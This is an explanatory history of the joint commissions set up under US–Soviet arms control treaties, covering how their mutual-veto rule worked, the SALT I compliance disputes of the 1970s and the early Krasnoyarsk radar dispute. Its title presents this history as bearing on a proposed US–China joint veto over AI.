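# US–Soviet Arms Control Commissions and the Case for a US–China Joint Veto over AI

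## What the commissions were and how they took decisions

Between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their nuclear forces through a series of bilateral treaties. Each of the main treaties had a joint commission, a standing body with one delegation from each country, which handled questions about carrying out the treaty. The commissions had no staff of their own and could decide nothing unless both governments agreed. Their record is relevant to whether the United States and China could govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through a body in which each holds a veto.

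### The treaties in outline

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, the two governments signed two agreements, together called SALT I. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, ran for five years. It barred both sides from building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and limited submarine missile launchers to the number in service or under construction, with an allowance for replacing older ones.

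The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy, within three years, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 then cut long-range missiles and bombers, which reduced the warheads on those systems by close to 50 per cent, according to Podvig and Woolf (2019) in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*.

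New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It expired on 5 February 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty's text.

### National technical means, and no agency

The two governments at first checked on each other using national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which work without the other side's help. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. The Interim Agreement repeated these terms.

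Treaties from 1987 onward added on-site cooperation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five. The parties carried out the inspections themselves, and each analysed the results on its own.

The two powers never created an autonomous organization to collect data, rule on disputes and enforce the limits. Podvig and Woolf contrast this with many multilateral arms conventions, which do have one. The treaty texts contain no reason for the choice, but it was probably due partly to what the treaties limited. Missile silos, submarines under construction and large radars are hard to hide from satellites. Each side could count them for itself, so Washington and Moscow would have learned little from an agency.

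A missed violation would also have done less harm than one might expect. Podvig and Woolf argue that some of the treaties did little more than codify the forces the two sides would probably have chosen anyway, and that exceeding such limits would have brought little military gain. From the 1970s on, negotiators asked whether a party could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, a US negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the INF Treaty met this standard. The standard suited two very large arsenals, but it would be less suitable for a competition in which a small breach could decide the outcome.

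### The founding texts of the SCC

The first commission was the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which served both halves of SALT I. The idea dates from the opening session of the talks in 1969, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short account from the time. Both delegations expected that problems would inevitably arise once an agreement was in force, and they wanted a permanent place to discuss them. They settled the text early, and it became Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. Within the commission the parties were to:

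- consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might look ambiguous;
- provide, voluntarily, whatever information either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
- consider changes in the strategic situation that had a bearing on the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems where the treaty required it;
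- consider proposals for making the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Under five of the seven tasks in Article XIII, the parties need only consider something, and under another they provide information that each may withhold. Only the task of dismantling surplus ABM systems calls for agreement. The article therefore gives the commission very little power, judicial or otherwise.

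Article XIII named the commission, and the two governments set out its organization in a memorandum of understanding of 21 December 1972. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy commissioner and as many staff as it saw fit. The commission was to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The memorandum also made the commission responsible for a third agreement, a 1971 US–Soviet accord on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

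The commissioners settled procedure last, signing regulations of nine short paragraphs at the first official meeting on 30 May 1973. They took turns presiding. Either could raise any matter within the commission's competence, with advance notice where possible, and could write to the other between sessions. They could set up working groups. If they recorded the results of a discussion, they made two copies, each in English and Russian, with equal authority. Each side paid its own expenses.

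The regulations also made the proceedings private, which, according to the American account of 1976, allowed "direct and frank exchanges" about weapons. By May 1976 the commission had held eight sessions, lasting from just over two weeks to about eleven. The Soviet commissioner at the time, G. I. Ustinov, was a general with a diplomat, Viktor Karpov, as his deputy, while the American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, was a civilian with a general as his deputy.

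The SCC's privacy kept outsiders from seeing some of what it had decided. Five agreements that it reached between 1974 and 1985 stayed secret until the United States proposed their release in August 1991 and Russia later consented. The oldest set out how to demolish a missile launcher, a procedure with little military sensitivity.

### The two-key rule

Under these texts, a commission acts only when both governments agree. This is the two-key rule, or mutual veto. None of the texts contains a voting rule or provides for a neutral chair or an arbiter to resolve deadlocks. The SCC's founding documents do not state the two-key rule for all its business, so readers have to infer it from phrases about particular matters.

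Some of those phrases explicitly require both sides to agree. The commission could not publish its proceedings "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". It held its regular sessions "on dates mutually agreed by the Commissioners". Under Article VIII of the treaty, the parties had to dismantle surplus systems "under agreed procedures within the shortest possible agreed period of time". Under Article XIV, only "agreed amendments" could enter into force.

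Elsewhere the rule is implied. The memorandum let the commission amend its regulations "as it deems appropriate", and the 1974 dismantling protocol used the same words about its procedures. Neither text explains how a body with two sides and no vote or tie-breaking vote would make that judgment. The only workable reading is that both sides had to agree. The text on compliance gives even less guidance, since the parties undertook only to "consider" the questions. A joint answer would need both governments' agreement, and the article does not require them to reach one.

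The written decisions of later commissions show the rule in practice. In February 2012, New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission settled how much flight-test data the two countries would exchange that year. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) names the American and Russian delegations and records that they both agreed to exchange data from one launch each.

Either commissioner could call a session of the SCC and raise a question without the other's permission, so neither side could keep an embarrassing subject from coming up. Each side could still veto any action on it.

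The commissioners did not have final authority. On the American side, the SCC worked under what the CIA paper calls "Presidentially-approved instructions." These limited even the negotiation of the draft regulations. *Standing Consultative Commission*, a December 1972 memorandum by the U.S. SALT Delegation, records Graybeal telling a Soviet counterpart that a compromise they had reached, subject to approval from above, was causing him difficulty with his instructions.

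Sixteen years later, delegates had less discretion. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* contains the orders for the American delegation to the 1988 review of the ABM Treaty. The delegates had to deliver their main statements "as written and approved in Washington", ask before changing anything of substance, and send any new Soviet proposal home. A skilled commissioner can make this kind of channel between two governments work better, but he cannot produce an agreement that his government does not want.

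### How the later commissions differed

The INF Treaty created the Special Verification Commission (SVC), START created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), and New START created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). All three kept the two-key rule. They differed mainly in when the parties had to meet and how much they could keep confidential.

| Commission | Where its rules stood | Sessions | Compliance questions | Secrecy |
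|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC (SALT I, 1972) | Memorandum of 1972, regulations of 1973 | At least two a year, more if either side asked | "Consider" them | Private unless both commissioners consented |
| SVC (INF, 1987) | Later memorandum | When either side asked | "Resolve" them | Not set in the treaty article |
| JCIC (START, 1991) | Protocol to the treaty | When either side asked | Special sessions for urgent concerns | Work confidential, written agreements open unless the commission agreed otherwise |
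| BCC (New START, 2010) | Protocol to the treaty | At least two a year unless both agreed otherwise | "Resolve" them | As for the JCIC |

The change from "consider" to "resolve" made the goal more ambitious but added no power, because the parties still had to resolve questions together. Article XIII of the INF Treaty, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), commits them to meet "if either Party so requests" and leaves the rest to their agreement. It did not define the commission's procedures, so negotiating a memorandum about them became one of the first items of business, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

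Because the SVC met only on request, it could go years without a session, which the SCC's fixed calendar had guarded against. Tabirian (2016) noted in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* that the SVC's November 2016 meeting in Geneva was its first since 2003. A fixed calendar does not guarantee regular meetings either. In 1988 Washington wanted to skip the SCC's second session of the year, and it argued in its instructions to the delegation that nothing in the 1972 memorandum prevented the two parties from agreeing to hold fewer than two.

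START went furthest in setting deadlines. Under the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party with an urgent worry about compliance could demand a special session. The other side had seven days to reply and could delay the session by no more than ten days from the proposed date. The session could last at most 30 days. The complaining party could also propose a visit to the suspect site. The deadlines had little force here, because the other side could propose a different method and a visit under this procedure required both sides' agreement.

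### What holds when one side says no

A veto is hard to evaluate because its effect depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the two sides do not agree. If the default suits one government, that government gains from deadlock and can wait. Three kinds of decision show how much a veto's effect varies.

Suppose one side has more ABM launchers than the treaty allows. Article VIII requires it to destroy or dismantle the surplus, but both parties must agree on the method and timetable. If that side rejects every proposal, it is still obliged to remove the launchers, but they stay in place because no method or date has been agreed, and the deadlock works in its favour.

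Under the Interim Agreement's allowance for submarines, by contrast, deadlock favoured the side that was content with the existing numbers. The agreement let a party build missile submarines beyond the freeze as replacements for older launchers, provided it did so "under procedures established by the Parties". Without agreed procedures, a government that wanted new submarines had no clear right to exceed the freeze.

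The delegations negotiated both sets of procedures together and finished by the end of their third session, in June 1974. The foreign ministers signed them on 3 July. The mixed defaults may have helped, since a government that stalled on one text put the other text at risk, but practicality may have helped as much.

The parties wrote exact rules so that each could check the other's compliance by satellite. After dismantling, any reactivation of a site had to be visible to national technical means and take about as long as building a new one. A supplement of October 1976 added detail for ABM launchers being replaced. The owner had to break up a silo's concrete to a depth of at least five metres, finish within three months of starting, and leave the shaft open for six months so that the other side had time to photograph it.

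Either party could propose an amendment to the ABM Treaty, and the SCC could discuss it. The amendment took effect only if both parties agreed to it and then completed the same steps as for the original treaty, which in the United States included Senate approval. New START kept this arrangement. The State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) explains that the BCC could adjust technical details in the protocol by itself, but treaty amendments still needed the Senate's advice and consent.

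If one side rejects an amendment, the existing text stands. The veto therefore protects whichever government prefers the treaty as it is and puts the other at a growing disadvantage, especially as technology changes. The 1972 negotiators partly anticipated this problem. They attached an agreed statement (a text setting out how both parties will interpret or apply a treaty term) on future missile defences "based on other physical principles". Under that statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), specific limits on such systems would be subject to discussion under Article XIII and agreement under Article XIV.

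The statement does not specify what rule applies if the discussion fails. Its opening words link it to the ban on deploying anything outside the permitted areas, which suggests that the ban continues in the meantime.

A **compliance finding** is a formal judgment of whether a party is keeping its obligations. If one government believes the other has built a forbidden radar, it can raise the matter in the SCC without anyone's permission. The other side may explain itself, correct the problem, or accept an agreed statement that settles the rule for the future. The SCC handled its first disputes, in the 1970s, in these ways.

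The accused may also deny the charge. Then there is no joint finding, because that requires the accused's agreement, and the radar stays up. Within the commission, this default favours the accused whether or not the charge is sound. The commission also could not impose sanctions on a violator, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

### Each government its own judge

Outside the commission, each government was much freer to accuse the other. From the beginning, each decided for itself whether the other was complying, using its own data and analysts, and needed nobody's consent to reach or announce a verdict. Podvig and Woolf stress that such verdicts are nearly always a matter of judgment, because treaty language can be vague and the evidence ambiguous, and that political considerations sometimes outweigh technical ones. Because there was no arbiter, a government that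 had violated a treaty could not veto the other's finding, but that finding carried only as much weight as the accused government and the public chose to give it.

The American instructions of 1988 show how a government could use this freedom. Washington had already concluded that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, and it did not ask the commission to confirm this. It told its delegates to demand that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and to warn that the United States would otherwise have to consider declaring a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the injured party suspend or end a treaty. The delegates were also to reserve the right to "appropriate and proportionate responses".

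As a last resort, a party could withdraw from the ABM Treaty under Article XV on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to describe the events to the other party, which had no right to reject the explanation. The Interim Agreement contained the same clause, and New START shortened the notice to three months.

Withdrawal was also a bargaining tool from the start. On 9 May 1972, before the ABM Treaty was signed, the American delegation said that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardize US supreme interests, and that if it did, the United States would have a basis for withdrawing. The two-key rule could stop either government from changing the treaty alone, but not from leaving it. NTI dates the American notice of withdrawal to 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months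 later.

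## The Standing Consultative Commission and the first SALT disputes, 1972 to 1980

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with SALT I, and the Soviet Union had raised six about American compliance. They took most of these to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which met in private, so much of the public record comes from a single hearing. On 25 September 1979 the first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, and his successor, Robert Buchheim, testified behind closed doors to senators who were considering SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons that the two governments had signed in June. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the transcript, with deletions, that November as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The volume includes a State Department report from July 1979, *Compliance with SALT I Agreements*, which goes through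 the complaints one by one.

In a written answer to the committee, Buchheim said that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. Critics of SALT did not believe this. In *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, John Behuncik replied to an earlier version of the State Department's report and doubted that the two sides had definitively resolved the issues. The cases support Buchheim on some points and Behuncik on others.

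### The dismantling procedures of 1974

Complaints took up only a small part of the commission's time. Buchheim told the senators that it spent most of its sessions on carrying out the agreements. Its first large task was to write procedures for getting rid of old weapons. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missile launchers, but each one beyond 740 had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea.

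The Americans arrived with strict, detailed proposals. Graybeal estimated from memory that they got about 80 per cent of what they first asked for. Strict terms put little burden on the United States because, as he put it, "We were not dismantling; the Soviets were." The Soviets still had a reason to settle, because they wanted to send their new submarines to sea.

One of the last open points was where each side could break up old submarines. Declassified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) show how the two delegations settled it. At 10.30 on the night of 18 June, the Soviet deputy commissioner, Viktor Karpov, telephoned Graybeal to say that word had come from Moscow. They met at eleven. The Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, handed over a sentence that limited the work to shipyards, on named coasts of each country, that built and repaired submarines. Graybeal added the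 words "or destruction" after "dismantling", checked that the Soviet word for "plants" meant the same as the American "major shipyards", and stated for the record that the Atlantic coast of the United States included the Gulf coast.

Ustinov accepted all this and said Moscow had also told him to initial the texts in Geneva so that they would be ready to sign at the coming summit. The two staffs compared the English and Russian versions through the night, and the commissioners initialled them some time after two in the morning. To avoid speculation, they agreed to tell the press how long the meetings had lasted but not at what hour they were held. The commissioners could tidy the wording themselves, but even a sentence about shipyards had to wait for word from Moscow. The summit gave both governments a deadline.

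The procedures required the owner to begin dismantling the old launchers by the day the replacement submarine began its sea trials, defined as the day it first moved under its own power away from the harbour where it was built or fitted out. From that day, the owner had four months to finish dismantling a launcher on land and six months to finish dismantling a submarine.

At a silo, the owner had to remove the missiles and launch equipment, dismantle or destroy the doors, launch tube and top structure, and leave the hole open for six months before filling it. With an old submarine, it could scrap the boat, remove the missile section or, on some older boats, cut out the launch tubes and the hull above them. This work had to take place in the open, with the launch tube hatches open throughout. At the start of each regular session, the two sides told each other what they had finished and what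 was under way.

With such exact deadlines, a government that fell behind would find it hard to deny.

### How a complaint reached Geneva

An American interagency working group studied any intelligence that suggested a breach, and the president decided whether to raise it. Graybeal said that Soviet complaints reached the top of the American government the same day, and the replies he received convinced him that his own questions went equally high in Moscow. He dated the first compliance complaints in the SCC to a special session that the United States requested in early 1975, probably the session of 28 January to 13 February in a CIA list of dates.

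Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet delegates insisted on about an equal number of compliance topics for each side, so each side's conduct took up roughly half of the time spent on compliance. Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint was real and legitimate, the one about shelters over American missile silos.

Another question concerned 177 launchers for the Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had retired by 1966. The government had sold some of the sites, and Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, recalled that one in his state of Idaho now held pesticides. The Americans supplied information on the launchers, and discussion stopped in mid-1975. SALT II later exempted the launchers from dismantling.

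Soviet delegates also watched for balance in small things. In the thesis chapter *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, Everard retells Graybeal's story about a session when the usual American meeting room was unavailable. Graybeal asked the Soviet side to host twice in a row, and they immediately suspected a trick because the guest normally spoke first.

### Silos said to be for launch control

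In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. According to the Heritage Foundation there were about 150, and they reportedly had blow-away doors and suspension equipment like a missile launcher's. If they were meant for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement's ban on new launchers. The Soviets replied that they were hardened posts for controlling the launch of missiles in other silos. The two sides discussed the matter through 1975 and 1976, and the United States closed it in early 1977 because its own intelligence indicated that the silos were control posts.

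Senator Gordon Humphrey later complained that the United States took seven years from the first silo construction in 1970 to "resolve" the question, and then merely accepted the Soviet position. Everard replies that the United States questioned the Soviet Union in June 1973, within three to six months of detecting the silos added that year, and that the SCC held only eight routine meetings in the four years of discussion. If Graybeal was right that the commission heard its first complaints in 1975, the United States must have raised its June 1973 question through another channel.

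Accepting the Soviet position was reasonable if it was true. Behuncik himself thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles when the United States was certain to notice. He was more concerned about the older control posts that the new ones replaced. If the older posts stayed in use, the new silos might serve some other purpose. The State Department did not address this in 1979 either. The United States did, however, get an answer to the main question without relying on the Soviet Union's word.

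### The air-defence radar

Graybeal considered the dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, potentially among the most damaging. Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving such systems the ability to counter long-range missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". According to Behuncik, the Soviet Union had SA-5s around some 110 urban areas, so upgrading them could have created a national missile defence. In 1973 and 1974 American sensors picked up signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking long-range missiles as they came down over an ABM test range.

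When the United States raised this, the Soviet side denied that it had tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and said the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or instrumentation (following one's own missiles during a test). The United States had supplied this argument in a unilateral statement of April 1972 on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant, which exempted radars used for these purposes. Graybeal admitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the statement "may have hurt us".

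The radar activity stopped soon after the complaint. Behuncik, citing intelligence sources, wrote that the Soviet Union had by then carried out more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the data it wanted. Nobody outside Moscow established what the tests were for, and the State Department called them ambiguous.

Graybeal said Washington had good reasons for not raising the matter sooner, but the published transcript does not include them. The delay mattered because testing continued by default, though the damage was probably small. According to the 1979 report, the SA-5 would have needed far more testing, and visible changes to its other components, before it could stop long-range missiles, and the United States had seen no such changes.

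### The launchers dismantled late

In early 1976 the Soviet Union had 51 old launchers to dismantle and was about to miss the four-month deadline. Washington decided to complain, but the Soviet side first admitted that work on 41 of them was late. It gave technical reasons and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was done. The State Department said in the 1979 report that the Soviet Union had met both conditions.

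Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson gave a different account in the *Washington Post*, writing that Moscow had falsely reported the work complete in June and that the launchers had stood until October. Church read the column aloud and asked the witnesses about it. Graybeal answered that the Soviet Union did eventually get back on schedule, while Raymond McCrory of the CIA mainly explained a separate episode from 1975. The transcript has several deletions here, and the remaining text contains no direct reply about October, so it is uncertain whether the Soviet Union kept its promised date.

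Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only one he knew of. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie objected that the procedures defined what the agreement required, so breaking them was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself. McCrory deferred to the lawyers on that question. Graybeal confirmed that the procedures bound both countries as fully as any other international agreement.

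Behuncik saw the smaller discrepancies that followed as a sign that Moscow would take whatever advantage it could. But the charge that a question was closed without an answer is weak here, because the United States obtained an admission, a new date and a halt to sea trials, which kept finished submarines in port. It could press this hard because both governments had signed the same deadline and satellites could show who had missed it.

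### Covers, nets and shelters

Each side also accused the other of breaking the SALT I ban on deliberate concealment, which exempted existing construction practices.

During 1974 the United States noticed a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet weapons programmes. Behuncik described canvas covers and planking over parts of the yard at Severomorsk where the Soviet Union built missile submarines, and reported that the Soviets defended covering such work as a long-standing practice. The Americans stated their concern, and in early 1975 they concluded that there no longer appeared to be "an expanding pattern" of concealment. Behuncik asked whether the existing covers had stayed in place. His criticism holds in this case, because the State Department repeated the phrase in 1979 without answering his question.

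A second complaint produced a clearer result. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a missile silo being converted at a test range, and it raised the matter first in the SALT II talks. The Soviet Union maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but it removed the net.

The dispute over American shelters at Minuteman missile silos followed a similar course. Crews had used small shelters since 1962 to protect their work from the weather. In 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters only protected against the weather, but in early 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviet side said that they still interfered with verification. The United States gave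 them up in May 1979, while settling a related SALT II question about how to tell two types of Minuteman apart. The two governments then wrote into SALT II that neither would use silo shelters that impeded verification.

The United States never accepted that the shelters had broken the agreement, and the Soviet Union never accepted that the net had. The commission suited this kind of outcome because either government could change what it was doing without admitting a violation, and the other could see the change from space.

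### A test range missing from the list

In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its long-range test missiles landed. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars for testing only at "current or additionally agreed" ranges. Shortly before the treaty was signed, the American delegation had given the Soviet delegates a list of both countries' ranges that did not include Kamchatka. The Soviet delegates had neither confirmed nor corrected the list. But an older ABM radar had already stood on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed, so Moscow could argue that it was a current range.

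In June 1978 Behuncik complained that the Soviet reply was vague, since Moscow had said only that it would be "prepared to consider" Kamchatka a current range. According to the 1979 report, the Soviet side had by then acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were its only two ABM test ranges, and the SCC had reached an agreement clarifying how either side could establish a new one. An American list that was not binding in 1972 had become a rule for both sides. Both governments gained something, as the Soviet Union kept its radar and the United States got a complete list of Soviet ranges.

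### The SS-19 and the limits of a one-sided definition

The United States had less success with the SS-19, a missile that Moscow badly wanted. Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it set no boundary between the two. The American negotiators had proposed counting as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light one, the Soviet SS-11, at about 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation refused. Graybeal believed that the delegation knew the size of the coming SS-19 and would not agree to a limit that ruled it out.

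On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the Americans therefore stated the definition unilaterally and added that they expected the Soviet side to "give due account" to it. The Soviet side made clear that it did not agree.

The agreed limit applied only to the silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo's volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so an increase of 15 per cent in both would, as Behuncik pointed out, enlarge it by about 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is roughly 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the increase could apply to only one dimension or be shared between the two. Graybeal said the limit was meant to keep a much bigger missile, the SS-9, out of silos built for the SS-11, and that nobody should have dreamed the limit would stop the SS-19.

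The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, and American analysts needed time to measure it. By Behuncik's figures, it had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the SS-11 it replaced. In early 1975 the United States complained in the SCC, but only that the missile was inconsistent with a statement the United States itself had made in 1972. The State Department accepted that the SS-19 did not violate the Interim Agreement.

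The commission could not make the American definition binding without the agreement of the Soviet government, which had already refused it. In principle, the two sides could have used the commission to adopt a new definition as an amendment, but according to *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, neither had ever chosen to amend an agreement that way. They moved the question to the SALT II talks instead. Graybeal approved, because he thought a government that negotiated the same issue in two places risked having to "buy the same horse twice".

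SALT II separated light missiles from heavy ones by their weight at launch and their throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its targets. The two governments set the line at the SS-19, making it the largest missile that still counted as light, and the Soviet Union kept its SS-19s.

Buchheim's claim does not hold for the SS-19. The Soviet Union had not stopped deploying the missile, and better intelligence had confirmed the American concern about its size. But by Behuncik's own account, the failure lay in the 1972 negotiations. He quoted the analyst Colin Gray, who wrote that the Soviet Union had violated only a unilateral American understanding of what "light" meant. The commission had no agreed rule to apply, so the default outcome favoured the side that was building. It probably also mattered that Moscow could easily take down a net or switch off a radar, whereas giving up the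 SS-19 would have meant losing a major weapon.

The senators worried that the United States was about to repeat the mistake. John Glenn had asked the State Department for a full list of the unilateral statements attached to SALT II, and administration officials had told the committee that Soviet silence amounted to acceptance. Both commissioners disagreed. Buchheim said that such statements never legally bound the other side, and Graybeal warned that silence left the other side free to act as it liked later. Jacob Javits suggested that the United States could usefully make such statements about its own intentions, because the Soviet Union would have a poor case for complaining if it ratified the treaty after hearing them.

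### The argument over privacy

The commissioners thought the SCC had worked largely because it was private. Graybeal explained that delegates could discuss an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately concluding that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. Buchheim added that Soviet delegates would tolerate being addressed in almost any way in a closed room, where the word "cheating" did come up. They reacted badly to the word in public. Everard found the same view on the Soviet side, where Alexei Arbatov, an arms control specialist, argued that misunderstandings were unavoidable in such complicated treaties and mostly technical, but that publicity would turn them into political conflicts.

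This evidence is limited, since the commissioners were judging their own work and had no public commission to compare it with. The late dismantling gives their judgment some support. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer at the hearing, thought the Soviet admission had been difficult for Moscow and must have needed approval from the highest leaders. Those leaders would probably have found a public admission harder to approve.

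Graybeal also thought that both sides needed clear definitions of what they were limiting to avoid misunderstandings, but that an exact number could lead the other side to design a weapon just outside it. He was glad that SALT I had set no figures for testing "in an ABM mode", because general language left the United States freer to challenge whatever it saw. The disputes suggest that such language also made it harder to obtain Soviet admissions. The Americans obtained one about the launchers, which were subject to an exact deadline. When they objected to the radar testing under a vaguer rule, the testing stopped but the Soviet Union conceded nothing.

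Muskie argued against secrecy. He said the public heard detailed accusations in the press but only general assurances from the government, and was more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody had specifically answered. The dismantling procedures, for example, were still secret in 1979 at Soviet request, so readers of Anderson's column could not look up the rule that Moscow had broken. Graybeal partly agreed. He wanted privacy while a question was under discussion, but thought the government should reconsider whether to publish the results.

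Glenn questioned Washington's own motives. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding reached in the SCC, but none saw the minutes of the interagency group that prepared the decisions on what to raise there. He said no president would be eager to report early violations of SALT II after a difficult campaign to sell it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that leaving a complaint unresolved would undermine the treaty. Both incentives are real, and without the interagency minutes senators had no good way to tell which was stronger.

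The privacy rule was weaker in practice than its wording suggested. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American side had made clear, while negotiating the rule, that no commissioner could veto an American government decision to release the proceedings. In February 1978 the United States published its first report on compliance with SALT I. The Soviet side objected in March, and the Americans explained why they thought the public needed the information. The Soviet side had not formally raised the matter again by July 1979, when the State Department published the longer version.

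## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a large radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) that year, but the Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989. Moscow had ended several disputes in the 1970s by taking down a net or switching off equipment, but this time it could comply only by giving up an expensive installation.

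### Why early-warning radars had to face outward

A missile defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. The 1972 negotiators recognized that these radars would take longer to build than the other parts of a nationwide defence. A country that already had the radars could add interceptors quickly, leaving the other side little time to respond.

Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of a missile attack, but a powerful warning radar might be able to guide interceptors too. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore allowed each party to deploy new early-warning radars only along the periphery of its territory, facing outward. A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles but, as Podvig and Woolf explain, cannot track them over the country's interior or guide interceptors against them there.

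Agreed Statement F, attached to the treaty, limited where the parties could put large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically from a fixed bank of antennas. The radars were allowed at permitted missile-defence sites, at test ranges, and on the periphery for early warning. The parties could also build them anywhere to track objects in space or to serve as national technical means of verification. But the negotiators never agreed on how to tell a space-tracking radar from a missile-defence one. The American diplomat Edward Ifft (1988) wrote in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* that this gap gave the Soviets their "cover story" for Krasnoyarsk.

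The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, according to the American instructions for the 1988 treaty review, published by the Office of the Historian. It faced north-east, across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, and filled a major gap in the country's early-warning coverage. Podvig and Woolf say the Soviet Union chose the location for convenience, which apparently mattered more than complying with the treaty.

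### The claim that it tracked spacecraft

The first exchange in the SCC became public through a leak. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report that the *Washington Times* had obtained. According to the report, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track crewed Soviet spacecraft and help to verify agreements on the use of outer space.

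Ellis answered that the radar could not see Soviet spacecraft enter orbit or land. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviet side had identified as early-warning radars. American officials later added that its beam was angled to watch the horizon, which suits a warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had other radars that were better at tracking satellites. Soviet delegates eventually conceded in the SCC that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space, according to a Russian representative to the commission whom Podvig interviewed in 2002.

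In the spring session of 1985, Soviet delegates repeated the space-tracking claim and argued that nobody could find a violation before the radar began to operate. They said that halting construction or dismantling the radar was "out of the question", according to an interagency paper in the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985). The argument for waiting was weak because Article VI regulated a radar's location and direction, which satellites could see during construction. A party that waited until the radar worked would also lose the years of warning that the rule gave it.

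Reagan (1984) told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 his administration called it a violation without qualification. The next month, *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985) reported that some experts accepted the Soviet account of the radar's purpose. That July, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to a group of American scientists that his country "unswervingly observes" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty*.

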